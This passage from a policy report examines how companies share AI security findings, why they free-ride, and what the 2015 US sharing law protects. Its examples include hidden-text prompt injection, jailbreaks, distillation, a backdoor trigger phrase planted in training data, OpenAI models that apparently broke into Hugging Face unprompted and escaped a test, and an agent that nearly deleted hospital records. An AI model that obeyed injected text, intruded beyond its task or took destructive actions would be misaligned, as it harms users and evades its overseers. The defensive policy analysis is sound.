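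ISACs can get some of that help through partnerships. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, started a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. Participants use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, so the pilot could help them. But the tools are for defending ordinary systems, and nothing in the pilot's description commits OpenAI to warn MS-ISAC about weaknesses in OpenAI's own models.

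#### A government fusion centre

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI fusion centre, where people from different organisations would combine what they know about a threat. The argument starts from a dispute that began on 12 June, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a narrow way of getting round the safeguards, and restored access on 30 June after the two reached an agreement. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules without an agreed set of facts.

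Hersman worries more about biological weapons than about cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have channels for discussing them, at least when the information is unclassified. There is no comparable channel for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. The government knows which groups are trying to get such weapons but keeps most of this secret, and the developer knows what people ask its model to do. Each needs the other's information to recognise a serious attempt. Other think tanks have made related proposals. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for AI risk information.

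The argument is convincing for a small number of very dangerous findings. The centre would do little for the bank, because few of the bank's engineers hold security clearances and officials would have to remove most of the detail before sending out a warning. Trust is another problem, as Hersman acknowledges. A developer that has seen the government withdraw a model over one weakness may hesitate to report the next. The centre would probably have to be separate from the officials who can order a withdrawal.

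#### Designation as critical infrastructure

AI is not one of the US government's critical infrastructure sectors. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation want to add it, with CISA as the lead agency. Their definition of the sector ranges from chips and data centres to models and the platforms that serve them. They argue that one attack could disrupt several other sectors at once because so many depend on a few models (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

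Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response and threat intelligence prepared for them. It would also cover physical attacks, which the other proposals hardly address. Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres, and ISACs routinely warn of such attacks.

Designation alone would not create a channel between companies, but it would give the sector a lead agency and a reason to choose its own ISAC, as other sectors have done. CISA already leads eight sectors, so it has good reach, but it may not have the people to analyse weaknesses in models. In February it was trying to refill its depleted staff. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that departments would fight over who would lead, and noted that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status. He expected the most advanced models to get some form of coverage eventually,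 perhaps within the existing information technology sector. Coverage within that sector would favour IT-ISAC.

#### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Expertise on models | Reach to organisations that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| New AI-ISAC | Strong if the leading developers join | Weak unless sector ISACs pass on its warnings |
| Existing ISACs | Limited without developers' help | Strong in sectors with a large ISAC |
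| Government fusion centre | Strong on dangerous uses, if developers trust it | Weak, because much of the information is secret |
| Critical infrastructure designation | Depends on the agency and centre that follow | Good through CISA, if it has the staff |

The proposals can be combined by dividing the work according to expertise and reach. Developers need somewhere to discuss weaknesses in detail with each other and, for the most serious threats, with intelligence agencies. The Frontier Model Forum already provides part of that for six companies. Banks and hospitals need only a short summary that names the model and its versions, describes the kind of attack, and includes a harmless test and a temporary fix. The sector ISACs could send that summary to members who already read their alerts.

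An AI-ISAC might therefore be small, with a few dozen developers and cloud companies as members. It could have a standing agreement with the National Council of ISACs to release a version of each warning that the council's members can pass on. In the bank's case, the developer would tell the AI-ISAC that one of its models follows instructions written in white text in emails, and FS-ISAC would send the test to every bank that afternoon. The bank would not have to join anything, pay another fee or learn which other companies the attacker had tried.

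This work does not strictly require a new organisation. The Forum could do it if it admitted more developers and agreed to send warnings beyond its own members, and IT-ISAC could do it if developers brought their findings there. A separate centre makes most sense if neither does. Developers may be reluctant to discuss unfixed weaknesses in a body built for a different industry, or smaller developers may remain shut out of the Forum. Officials could find out whether one is needed by asking the six members what they would share with ISACs today, and on what conditions, before settling the design in the memo.

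## Why would a company share a finding, and why would it keep quiet?

Most of the channels described so far are voluntary for companies. A company that reports a finding uses staff time and takes some risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. A company can also receive others' warnings without sending any of its own.

### The costs and benefits of one finding

Let c be the cost to a company of sharing a finding, r the company's own benefit from sharing it, and b the average saving for each of the other members of its ISAC. If the ISAC has n members, the group gains when r + (n − 1)b is greater than c, but the company gains only when r is greater than c.

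Suppose a bank with the hidden-text problem belongs to an ISAC with 50 members. Removing customer data and writing the report takes $2,000 of staff time. The report also has a 1% chance of leaking and costing the bank $300,000 in lost business. That adds an expected cost of $3,000, so c is $5,000. Advice from other members is worth $1,000 to the bank, and the bank's warning saves each of those members $400.

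| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 members together | $1,000 + (49 × $400) − $5,000 | Gain of $15,600 |
| The bank alone | $1,000 − $5,000 | Loss of $4,000 |

If every member shares one such finding a year, each gains $15,600. But a member that keeps quiet while the other 49 share gains $19,600, because it gets their warnings and pays nothing. Economists call this free riding. Each member does better by keeping quiet, but if they all do so, nobody gains.

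These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real ISACs. Lowering the bank's costs gives it more reason to share, whereas recruiting more members only raises the benefit to the group. If a standard form cut the cost of staff time to $500 and better confidentiality cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%, c would fall to $800 and the bank would gain $200 by sharing.

Some findings are not worth sharing, even for the group as a whole. If only five other members used an assistant with this weakness, the total benefit would be $3,000, less than the original cost of $5,000. An ISAC that asked members to report every odd chatbot answer could easily waste more of their time than it saved.

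### Two economic models

#### Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security, aiming to minimise that spending plus their expected losses from breaches. Spending makes a breach less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A firm also benefits from the other firm's spending, to the extent that the other firm shares what it learns.

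In the simplest version, a firm gets as much protection from a dollar of its partner's shared spending as from a dollar of its own. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each gets $3.33 million worth of protection from the other, so it can spend $6.67 million, a third less, and be as secure as before.

The arrangement breaks down if the firms can choose how much to share. If the first firm stops sharing, the second must again spend $10 million. The second firm still shares half of that, so the first gets $5 million worth of protection free and needs to spend only $5 million. It saves a further $1.67 million by breaking the agreement. The second firm has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, both spend $10 million again.

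In Gordon and colleagues' model, sharing takes no staff time and does not directly harm a firm's reputation. A firm keeps quiet because a partner that receives less help spends more on security, and the firm can benefit from that spending. They conclude that neither firm will share unless someone adds an incentive.

They also find that sharing does not always improve security, even when somebody enforces it. In one example, a firm cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it expects to lose from breaches.

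Gordon and colleagues' main remedy is for the sharing organisation to charge each of two firms for the other's actual losses from breaches, and to pay each a fixed sum equal to the other's expected losses if both shared fully. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for some of the damage. An ISAC would have trouble doing this because it would need to know every member's losses and chance of a breach. Gordon and colleagues also suggest subsidies for firms that share more, and government-subsidised insurance.

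#### Gal-Or and Ghose

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers and prices. In their model, two firms that sell competing products first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set their prices.

A firm that shares security information may lose customers if details of its breaches leak. But the information also makes a rival's customers more confident, so the rival can charge more, and the first firm then faces less pressure to keep its own price down. Up to a point, this gain outweighs the risk of a leak, so each firm shares some of its information but not all of it.

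When one firm shares more, its rival responds by sharing more. Firms with very similar products share the most, because they gain the most from weaker price competition. Large firms share more than small ones. If one firm commits to sharing before its rival joins, both share more than if they had decided at the same time.

The firms still share less than would be best for society, so Gal-Or and Ghose want governments to encourage them to coordinate their sharing, and the law to stop them from using the same meetings to fix prices.

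#### Where the models disagree

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | One firm's breach does not affect the other's profits | Firms compete on price, and customers care about security |
| Cost of sharing | No direct cost | Lost customers if details leak |
| Response to a partner that shares more | Spend less on security | Share more and spend more on security |
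| Outcome without added incentives | No sharing | Some sharing, but too little |

Gal-Or and Ghose's result holds only if customers reward firms for sharing. If sharing makes customers less confident, neither firm in their model shares anything. Free riding can also return when security costs rise with sales, such as when an outside provider charges by volume. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost on every sale, so the rival can cut its prices.

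Customers probably do not reward banks for sharing through an ISAC, because the warnings are confidential and few people choose a bank for the security groups it belongs to. The assumption that customers reward sharing is more plausible for companies that sell AI systems to other businesses, since those buyers often ask detailed questions about security. Gordon and colleagues leave out rivalry, although they acknowledge that a firm has another reason to keep quiet if it profits from a competitor's breach.

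Neither model has fully predicted what companies do. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. That fits their prediction, but ISACs were new then, and many companies may not have had one to join. Companies now share through ISACs, so a prediction of no sharing at all is too pessimistic.

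### What holds companies back

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) gives a more detailed picture of the obstacles. GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including an ISAC and councils that represent whole sectors, what made it harder for government and companies to share threat information. At least a third of the 21 named each of these six problems:

| Problem | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) |
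|---|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Slow sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Too little voluntary sharing | 9 | 0 |
| Information that companies cannot act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 |

Nine agencies complained that companies volunteer too little information. None of the other bodies did, and they were more likely to mention secrecy, vague warnings and a lack of resources. These counts don't measure how much sharing each problem prevented.

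#### Reputation and rivalry

A company that reports an attack has to trust everyone who handles the report. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two early cases that damaged this trust. In January 2003 the security company NGSS claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, had passed NGSS's findings to outsiders who might include competitors. NGSS stopped working with CERT. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

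ISACs try to reduce this risk by removing names and labelling warnings, although a distinctive AI product can still give its owner away.

CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* reports that Justice Department officials told the inspectors general who audit federal agencies that some companies also fear antitrust trouble if they share with competitors. Competition rules like FS-ISAC's ease this fear by keeping prices and business plans out of the discussion. These rules do not remove the commercial reason for silence, since a company may still prefer that a rival discover a weakness only after being harmed by it.

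#### Lawsuits and regulators

A report that a company shares to help others may later be used against it in a lawsuit. Mary Alexander Myers, a lawyer at Jones Day, told Global Finance that companies should assume regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain what they share. She advised them to consider this when deciding what to share and how.

Recent events in the United States suggest that companies act on such fears. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed a council where companies and agencies could discuss weaknesses without automatically having to make their meetings and records public. According to Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. The department promised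 a replacement, but companies were still waiting for it in February 2026.

The main legal remedy is the 2015 sharing law, which lapsed temporarily in September 2025. Threat Beat reports that some companies said they would keep sharing anyway, while others would not commit. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, expected other industries to share less. She was especially concerned about technology suppliers such as Microsoft and Google, according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. Banks would suffer if these suppliers shared less, because the suppliers can see attacks on many customers at once. Trade groups want strong legal protection for their members, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than the cancelled meeting.

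Fear of regulators can stop a company from reporting even when it faces no lawsuit. GAO cites inspectors general who found that some companies expected that cooperating with law enforcement would have bad business and regulatory consequences. Companies also did not understand how agencies would use and protect their information. FS-ISAC addresses this fear by excluding bank supervisors. A company that reports to the government has to rely instead on legal limits on how the government can use the information.

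#### Staff time

Thirteen of the 21 bodies told GAO that infrastructure companies often lack the money or staff to share effectively. One described organisations in its sector with 10 to 15 employees and few or no security specialists. CISA officials said a company with little money might reasonably replace its outdated equipment before spending anything on sharing.

Automated monitoring saves staff time because the company does not have to write a report for each attack. The Department of Energy helps fund a programme that detects malicious activity on energy companies' systems. More than 3,000 companies could join, but only 68 organisations had done so by June 2022. A similar CISA service for all sectors had about 15 participants in October 2022, when CISA was planning to close it. Saving staff time is evidently not enough by itself to persuade companies to join, since they may object to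 the cost or to having the government's equipment on their networks.

#### Doubtful quality

Companies have less reason to take part if the warnings they receive are poor. An ISAC told GAO that CISA's automated service for exchanging threat indicators did not tailor information to particular sectors, so companies could not always tell what to do with it. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* describes the service's output as "one all-inclusive feed", which a water utility, for example, would have to search for the few items relevant to it.

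CISA has since upgraded the service to improve its data and speed, according to GAO. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) reports that it still had only 87 participants from outside the federal government by 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the public collection of indicators that year. The total number of indicators rose, but the service could lose most of its material if that platform left.

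#### Clearance and secrecy

Agencies also withhold information from companies. Thirteen of the 21 bodies told GAO that limits on classified or sensitive material were a problem. When an agency holds a classified briefing, only companies with cleared staff can attend. The Transportation Security Administration sometimes learned from intelligence reports that attackers had targeted a transport company, but had difficulty getting the company's name and so could not warn it. Agencies had also restricted the use of some unclassified material, so international companies could not always see it.

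Classifying warnings can discourage companies from contributing, because they get less information back. CISA planned to make it easier to extract and release the unclassified parts of these warnings. By September 2025 it was also holding monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies and giving other agencies more unclassified briefings to pass on. But it had not assessed how these measures fitted with all the existing ways of sharing, so GAO considered its 2023 recommendation only partly addressed.

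#### GAO's 2026 report

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026, examines how attackers and defenders use AI. It draws on published research, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. One of the 16 options GAO offers policymakers is to improve the sharing of cyber threat information.

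The experts were discussing the difficulties of defending systems with AI tools, so their answers are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Still, experts on the newest threats are making a complaint that GAO heard about ordinary threats three years earlier. The two challenges may also be connected, because a company that faces several sets of rules needs more legal advice before it reports anything.

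### What AI adds

AI makes some of these drawbacks worse. Two recent studies help explain why. One covers the forms people use to report AI flaws, and the other covers AI companies' policies on accepting such reports.

#### Forms that ask for different things

To develop a common form for reporting AI flaws and incidents, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems belonging to AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academic researchers. Some of the security researchers in this group tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found.

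Reporting forms vary greatly in length. One OpenAI form has seven fields, MITRE's has 53, and CISA's has up to 20 required fields. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report.

Somebody who finds a trick that works on three developers' models may have to fill in three different forms. People who report flaws told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted reporting to be quick, but people who receive the reports wanted more detail. A developer may need to know the model's version, its settings and whether the customer used it through a website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

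Longpre and colleagues think the extra work of filling in several forms probably discourages reporting, but they did not measure how many reports it prevents. Most of the experts involved were from North America and Europe. A bank that reports only to its ISAC avoids most of these forms, but it would have to fill them in if it also wanted the model's developer to fix the problem.

#### No agreed threshold

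Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied which findings AI companies are willing to receive. They looked for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 companies, drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, and analysed the 168 policies and contact pages they found. They also used archived pages to see how the AI-related policies had changed up to August 2025.

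Researchers found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies they studied, and only 18% of the companies mentioned AI security issues in their policies. Among developers of AI models, only 8% lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI. Data science platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel. Some companies without a channel may accept reports by ordinary email, but an engineer at a bank, for example, would have to work out whom to contact.

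The policies that mention AI disagree on what counts. Piao and colleagues counted how often they accepted or excluded each type of finding:

| Type of finding | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
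| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies more readily accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security breaches. Most of them would probably accept the bank's finding, because the hidden text led to the theft of customers' data. If the same text had only made the assistant insult a customer, the bank might have had nowhere to report it.

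Eight companies said they excluded findings because there was too little demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because testers could not reproduce the problem. Reproducibility is a hard rule to apply to AI systems because a model can give different answers to the same question. A bank whose assistant leaks data once in 50 attempts has a serious problem, but its supplier may test the assistant ten times and see no leak.

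These policies describe what companies say they will accept but don't show what they do with a report. At least 20 companies changed the AI provisions in their policies in 2024, so some of the policies in the study are probably out of date.

#### No patch to issue

A company that reports an ordinary software flaw can usually expect a patch in return, but it may get much less for reporting a weakness in an AI model. Piao and colleagues found that OpenAI excluded some issues because it could not fix them directly. Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be "completely infeasible".

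This lowers r in the calculation above. The bank may spend a day documenting the weakness, only to hear from its supplier that the model works as intended. The bank may still benefit from telling other banks, which could suggest ways to limit the assistant's access, but it has less reason to tell the supplier, which understands the model best.

#### Details that may help attackers

The details of a finding that let other companies test their systems can also help attackers. With ordinary software, the danger falls as customers install a patch. But if nobody can fully fix a weakness in a model, a prompt that exploits it may remain dangerous for as long as people use that model.

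A leaked collection of ISAC warnings about AI would give attackers a lot of useful material. GAO's 2026 report describes a June case in which attackers had AI agents search security research for new techniques and then test malicious code against different security products. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed AI flaws would attract attackers. Their own system avoids keeping one by letting people create a report without storing it on a server.

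Sometimes the evidence itself is illegal. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a company may break the law by keeping or sending an example. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 systems explain what to do in this case, so a cautious company may delete the evidence and tell nobody.

#### Developers with few rivals

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share reports privately under their 2025 agreement, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that they do not share them. Still, someone who reports a flaw to one developer cannot count on the others hearing about it.

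Economic models support different predictions about whether leading AI developers will share security findings. These developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, which should encourage them to share, according to Gal-Or and Ghose. But a developer that finds a way to block an attack may prefer to advertise its model as safer than its competitors'. There are also so few leading developers that each can easily guess which company sent an anonymous report.

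### What makes members contribute

Companies share more readily when they know the people involved. Twenty of the 21 bodies in GAO's 2023 report said that strong relationships made sharing more effective, and fewer named any other factor. Treasury officials said that close ties with the financial sector's ISAC and council helped them work with companies on cyber threats, but they found it harder to build such ties with every company in the sector.

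Small groups make it easier for members to return favours and to notice who never contributes. Suppose ten banks from the earlier example form their own group. With fewer recipients, the chance of a leak falls from 1% to 0.1%, so sharing a finding costs $2,300. If every bank shares one finding a year, each gains $2,300 a year:

$1,000 + (9 × $400) − $2,300 = $2,300

A bank that keeps quiet gains $3,600 in the first year because it pays nothing, but it gains nothing in later years if the other banks then exclude it. After two years, a bank that shared would be $4,600 ahead, so keeping quiet pays only if the bank does not expect the group to last. Members of a group of thousands of firms would find it much harder to enforce this exclusion.

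Small groups also have a drawback, because a warning shared among only ten banks doesn't help the others. An ISAC can help them by sending all members a shorter version afterwards.

Anonymity makes it safer to contribute but can weaken reciprocity. If other members don't know who sent a warning, they can't return the favour or notice that a large bank has sent nothing for three years. The ISAC's staff usually do know, so they could privately ask quiet members whether they have anything to report. But they couldn't tell from silence alone whether a bank was hiding attacks or hadn't had any.

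A company that shares a finding may also learn something it could not have found out alone. Another bank might recognise a web address in the report and explain what the attacker does next. A bank that hides its involvement in a major incident could be left out of FS-ISAC's private channel for the affected firms when it needs it most.

AI suppliers can encourage reports by answering them. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI give a timetable for responding, compared with only 31% of the others. An engineer who gets a useful reply within a week is more likely to report the next problem.

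## What does the law protect when a company shares?

US companies rely mainly on the 2015 sharing law, which allows them to exchange certain security information with each other and with government, and protects them from some of the legal consequences. It does not require them to share or make them liable if they do not.

Before Congress passed the law, company lawyers in almost every sector warned that sharing threat information could lead to lawsuits or antitrust claims. According to Lawfare, these fears held back sharing even where the risk may not have been real. The law's protections therefore have to convince company lawyers as well as hold up in court, and they can do neither if the lawyers doubt that the law covers a finding about AI.

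### Which information the law covers

The protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The legal meaning of an indicator is much wider than an internet address or file fingerprint. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), it is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- probing of a system that appears intended to gather technical information about a threat or weakness
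- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, or unusual activity that suggests one
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker past a control
- unauthorised remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

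A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A filter that removes hidden text from emails would qualify. The law excludes measures that harm other people's systems without their consent, such as a program that damages the attacker's server.

Much of the protection depends on what counts as a security control, which the law defines as a safeguard against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat such a safeguard. The definition of a threat excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer service's terms.

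### Four AI findings

The law does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A company must therefore fit its finding into definitions that Congress wrote for other technology, and a court might interpret those definitions differently than the company's lawyers do.

#### A malicious prompt

The law's protection easily covers the hidden text in the bank's email. The text is a way to exploit a vulnerability, and the assistant's tendency to obey it is a software attribute that helped the attacker get past the bank's access controls. The bank could also share the address that received the data and describe what the attacker took.

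A prompt that only makes a chatbot break its content rules is harder to classify. If a user gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model's data may remain secret and intact and the service may keep running, so the rule the user bypassed may not be a "security control". A developer that warned its competitors about this prompt would have weaker protection than the bank, even though the finding might matter more.

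Distillation raises a similar doubt, because someone who trains a copy on a model's answers may use ordinary paid accounts and violate only the developer's terms. Michael Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks.

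#### A poisoned dataset

Suppose an intruder alters a developer's private training data so that its model ignores its safeguards whenever a certain phrase appears. The law probably covers the phrase, the fingerprints of the altered files and a method for finding them, because the intruder made an unauthorised change that harms the system's integrity.

The answer is less certain if the attacker posts the text on a public website and the developer's software collects it, because the attacker has not broken into anything and the First Amendment protects a lot of publishing. The developer could instead describe the weakness in its collection process, which accepted the text without checking it.

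Either way, the developer should share the planted passages and their sources, not the whole dataset. Only information necessary to describe or identify the problem counts as an indicator. A full dataset may also contain personal data and copyrighted work, and the law leaves intellectual property rights intact.

#### An AI agent that breaks into a system unprompted

The law's protection should apply to information about the Hugging Face break-in even though nobody told OpenAI's models to carry it out. The definition of a threat covers an action through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm security, and it does not mention a human attacker or a motive. Hugging Face could therefore share the flaws that the models exploited, and OpenAI could share how the models escaped from the test.

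It is less clear that the law covers an explanation of why the models behaved this way. The agent's task, tools and permissions could count as "any other attribute" of the threat. An account of how months of training encouraged the behaviour is less closely tied to any particular threat, though it might help other developers most.

The law protects only the act of sharing. If OpenAI sent its competitors a full account of the break-in, Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI for sending it, but could still sue over the break-in.

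#### A near miss

If an outsider tries to attack an AI system and fails, the company can share the method, the vulnerability and the "potential harm". Protection is least certain for a near miss that involved no attacker.

The law's special protections may not apply if the hospital shares how the engineer stopped an agent from deleting its patient records. The hospital could argue that this was an incident, which the law defines to include an event that "imminently jeopardizes" information without lawful authority. But the hospital had given the agent permission to delete records, and if there was no safeguard against deletion, the agent did not defeat one. A cautious lawyer might call the case an ordinary software mistake and advise the hospital not to count on the protections. The hospital could usually still share the story without them.

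### The protections and their conditions

The main protections are in two sections of the U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* and *Protection from liability*, and in the rules on sharing with the federal government that fall between those sections.

| Protection | What the company gets | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over the sharing or receipt of an indicator or defensive measure | Private entities only; the company must follow the law's rules, including those on personal data and on how to reach the government |
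| Antitrust | Exchanging indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat does not violate antitrust law | The exchange must help prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat; price-fixing and similar conduct remain illegal |
| Public records | Government bodies must withhold the information from public-records requests | A criminal prosecution may still require disclosure |
| Regulatory use | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action | It may inform new cybersecurity rules |

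#### Removing personal data

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information that is not directly related to a threat and remove any it finds. It can use software to do this. The duty covers only information that the company knows, at the time of sharing, to be about a specific person. The bank would have to delete its customers' names and balances but could keep the attacker's email address.

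AI logs make this harder because they can run to thousands of pages of customers' conversations. A bank that shared a short extract would have much less to check. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law.

#### What a customer or supplier can still sue over

Customers whose balances the attacker stole could not sue the bank for warning FS-ISAC, but they could sue it for failing to protect their data. The law also doesn't make the facts of the attack secret, so the customers' lawyers could look for them in the bank's logs and emails.

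The bank's contract with its AI supplier could also restrict what it shares. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the law does not override contracts or terms of service, so a clause that forbids the bank to disclose faults in the assistant could still apply. The bank would be safer negotiating an exception for security warnings before signing.

The law supports ISACs' confidentiality labels. A company or ISAC that receives an indicator must obey any lawful limits the sender places on sharing or using it. A member that forwarded a warning labelled amber to a journalist could therefore be breaking the law as well as the ISAC's rules.

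#### Choosing the right route to government

To keep its protection from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the federal government electronically must generally use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up messages about an indicator the company has already shared, and for a regulated company that tells its own federal regulator about a threat. A bank may email the FBI to report a crime, but the lawsuit protection probably would not cover that email.

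This condition matters to AI developers because they often deal with other agencies, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The president can add a second official channel after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but it cannot be at the Defense Department or its National Security Agency.

The government may use a shared indicator only for listed purposes. These include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children and prosecuting certain crimes, such as fraud and espionage. Sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. A supervisor could not use the indicator to penalise the bank's lawful activities, but it could still ask about AI assistants at the bank's next inspection.

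Protection also depends on who sends and receives the finding. The U.S. Code excludes foreign powers, including foreign governments, from the bodies that companies may share with under the law, so FS-ISAC's liaison with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre must rest on other legal grounds. State and local governments may share under the law, but the ban on lawsuits protects them only when they provide utilities such as water or electricity.

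### Antitrust and AI developers

The antitrust exemption allows two AI developers to tell each other about a prompt that works on both their models and to exchange the filters they use to block it. It probably would not cover an agreement to delay their next models until both had fixed the problem. The law does not permit competitors to exchange information about "future competitive planning", divide up a market or organise a boycott.

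The ban on exchanging customer lists could complicate distillation cases. A developer trying to find who is copying its model may want to tell competitors which accounts look suspicious. A few accounts linked to an attack are not a customer list in any ordinary sense, but a list of several thousand would worry a lawyer more, especially since distillation may not count as a threat.

A lawsuit has made the line between safety cooperation and illegal coordination more contentious. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow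 antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

The case concerns the pace of development, not warnings about attacks, so a win for the subscribers would not necessarily make those warnings illegal. The case may still make developers' lawyers more cautious about any meeting between competitors. The safest arrangement is for developers to share the finding and let each company decide on its own what to do about its products, much as FS-ISAC requires of banks.

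Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for security findings, because the 2015 sharing law already contains an antitrust exemption and developers mainly need to know whether regulators think it covers jailbreaks, distillation and misbehaving agents. However, courts would not have to follow the guidance, so private plaintiffs could still dispute what the exemption covers.

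### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years, in September 2025. Since then, Congress has extended the law three times and let it lapse twice. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) takes the dates of the lapses from CISA's guidance.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
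| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed, during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended in the bill that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended in a spending bill |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended in a September stopgap bill |

The September update of the Congressional Research Service's brief gives 11 December as the law's current end date. On 8 December, the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*. Congress still had to pass the bill.

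Companies can keep sharing during a lapse, but the law's protections do not apply to new exchanges. Information they shared earlier remains protected, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained after the first lapse.

It is unclear whether a later renewal covers the gap. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that Congress made the February extension by changing the law's end date. The amended law therefore describes one unbroken period starting in 2015, and a company could argue that this includes the days of the lapse. But CISA's guidance treats those days as unprotected, so it would be unwise to rely on that argument when sharing a sensitive finding.

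#### Has the uncertainty reduced sharing?

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the law for ten years. They argued that defenders have to share information faster because AI can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, and that how quickly they share depends on the law's "legal certainty" (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that without the law's protections, companies may be less willing to share, and the market for some cybersecurity services "may collapse".

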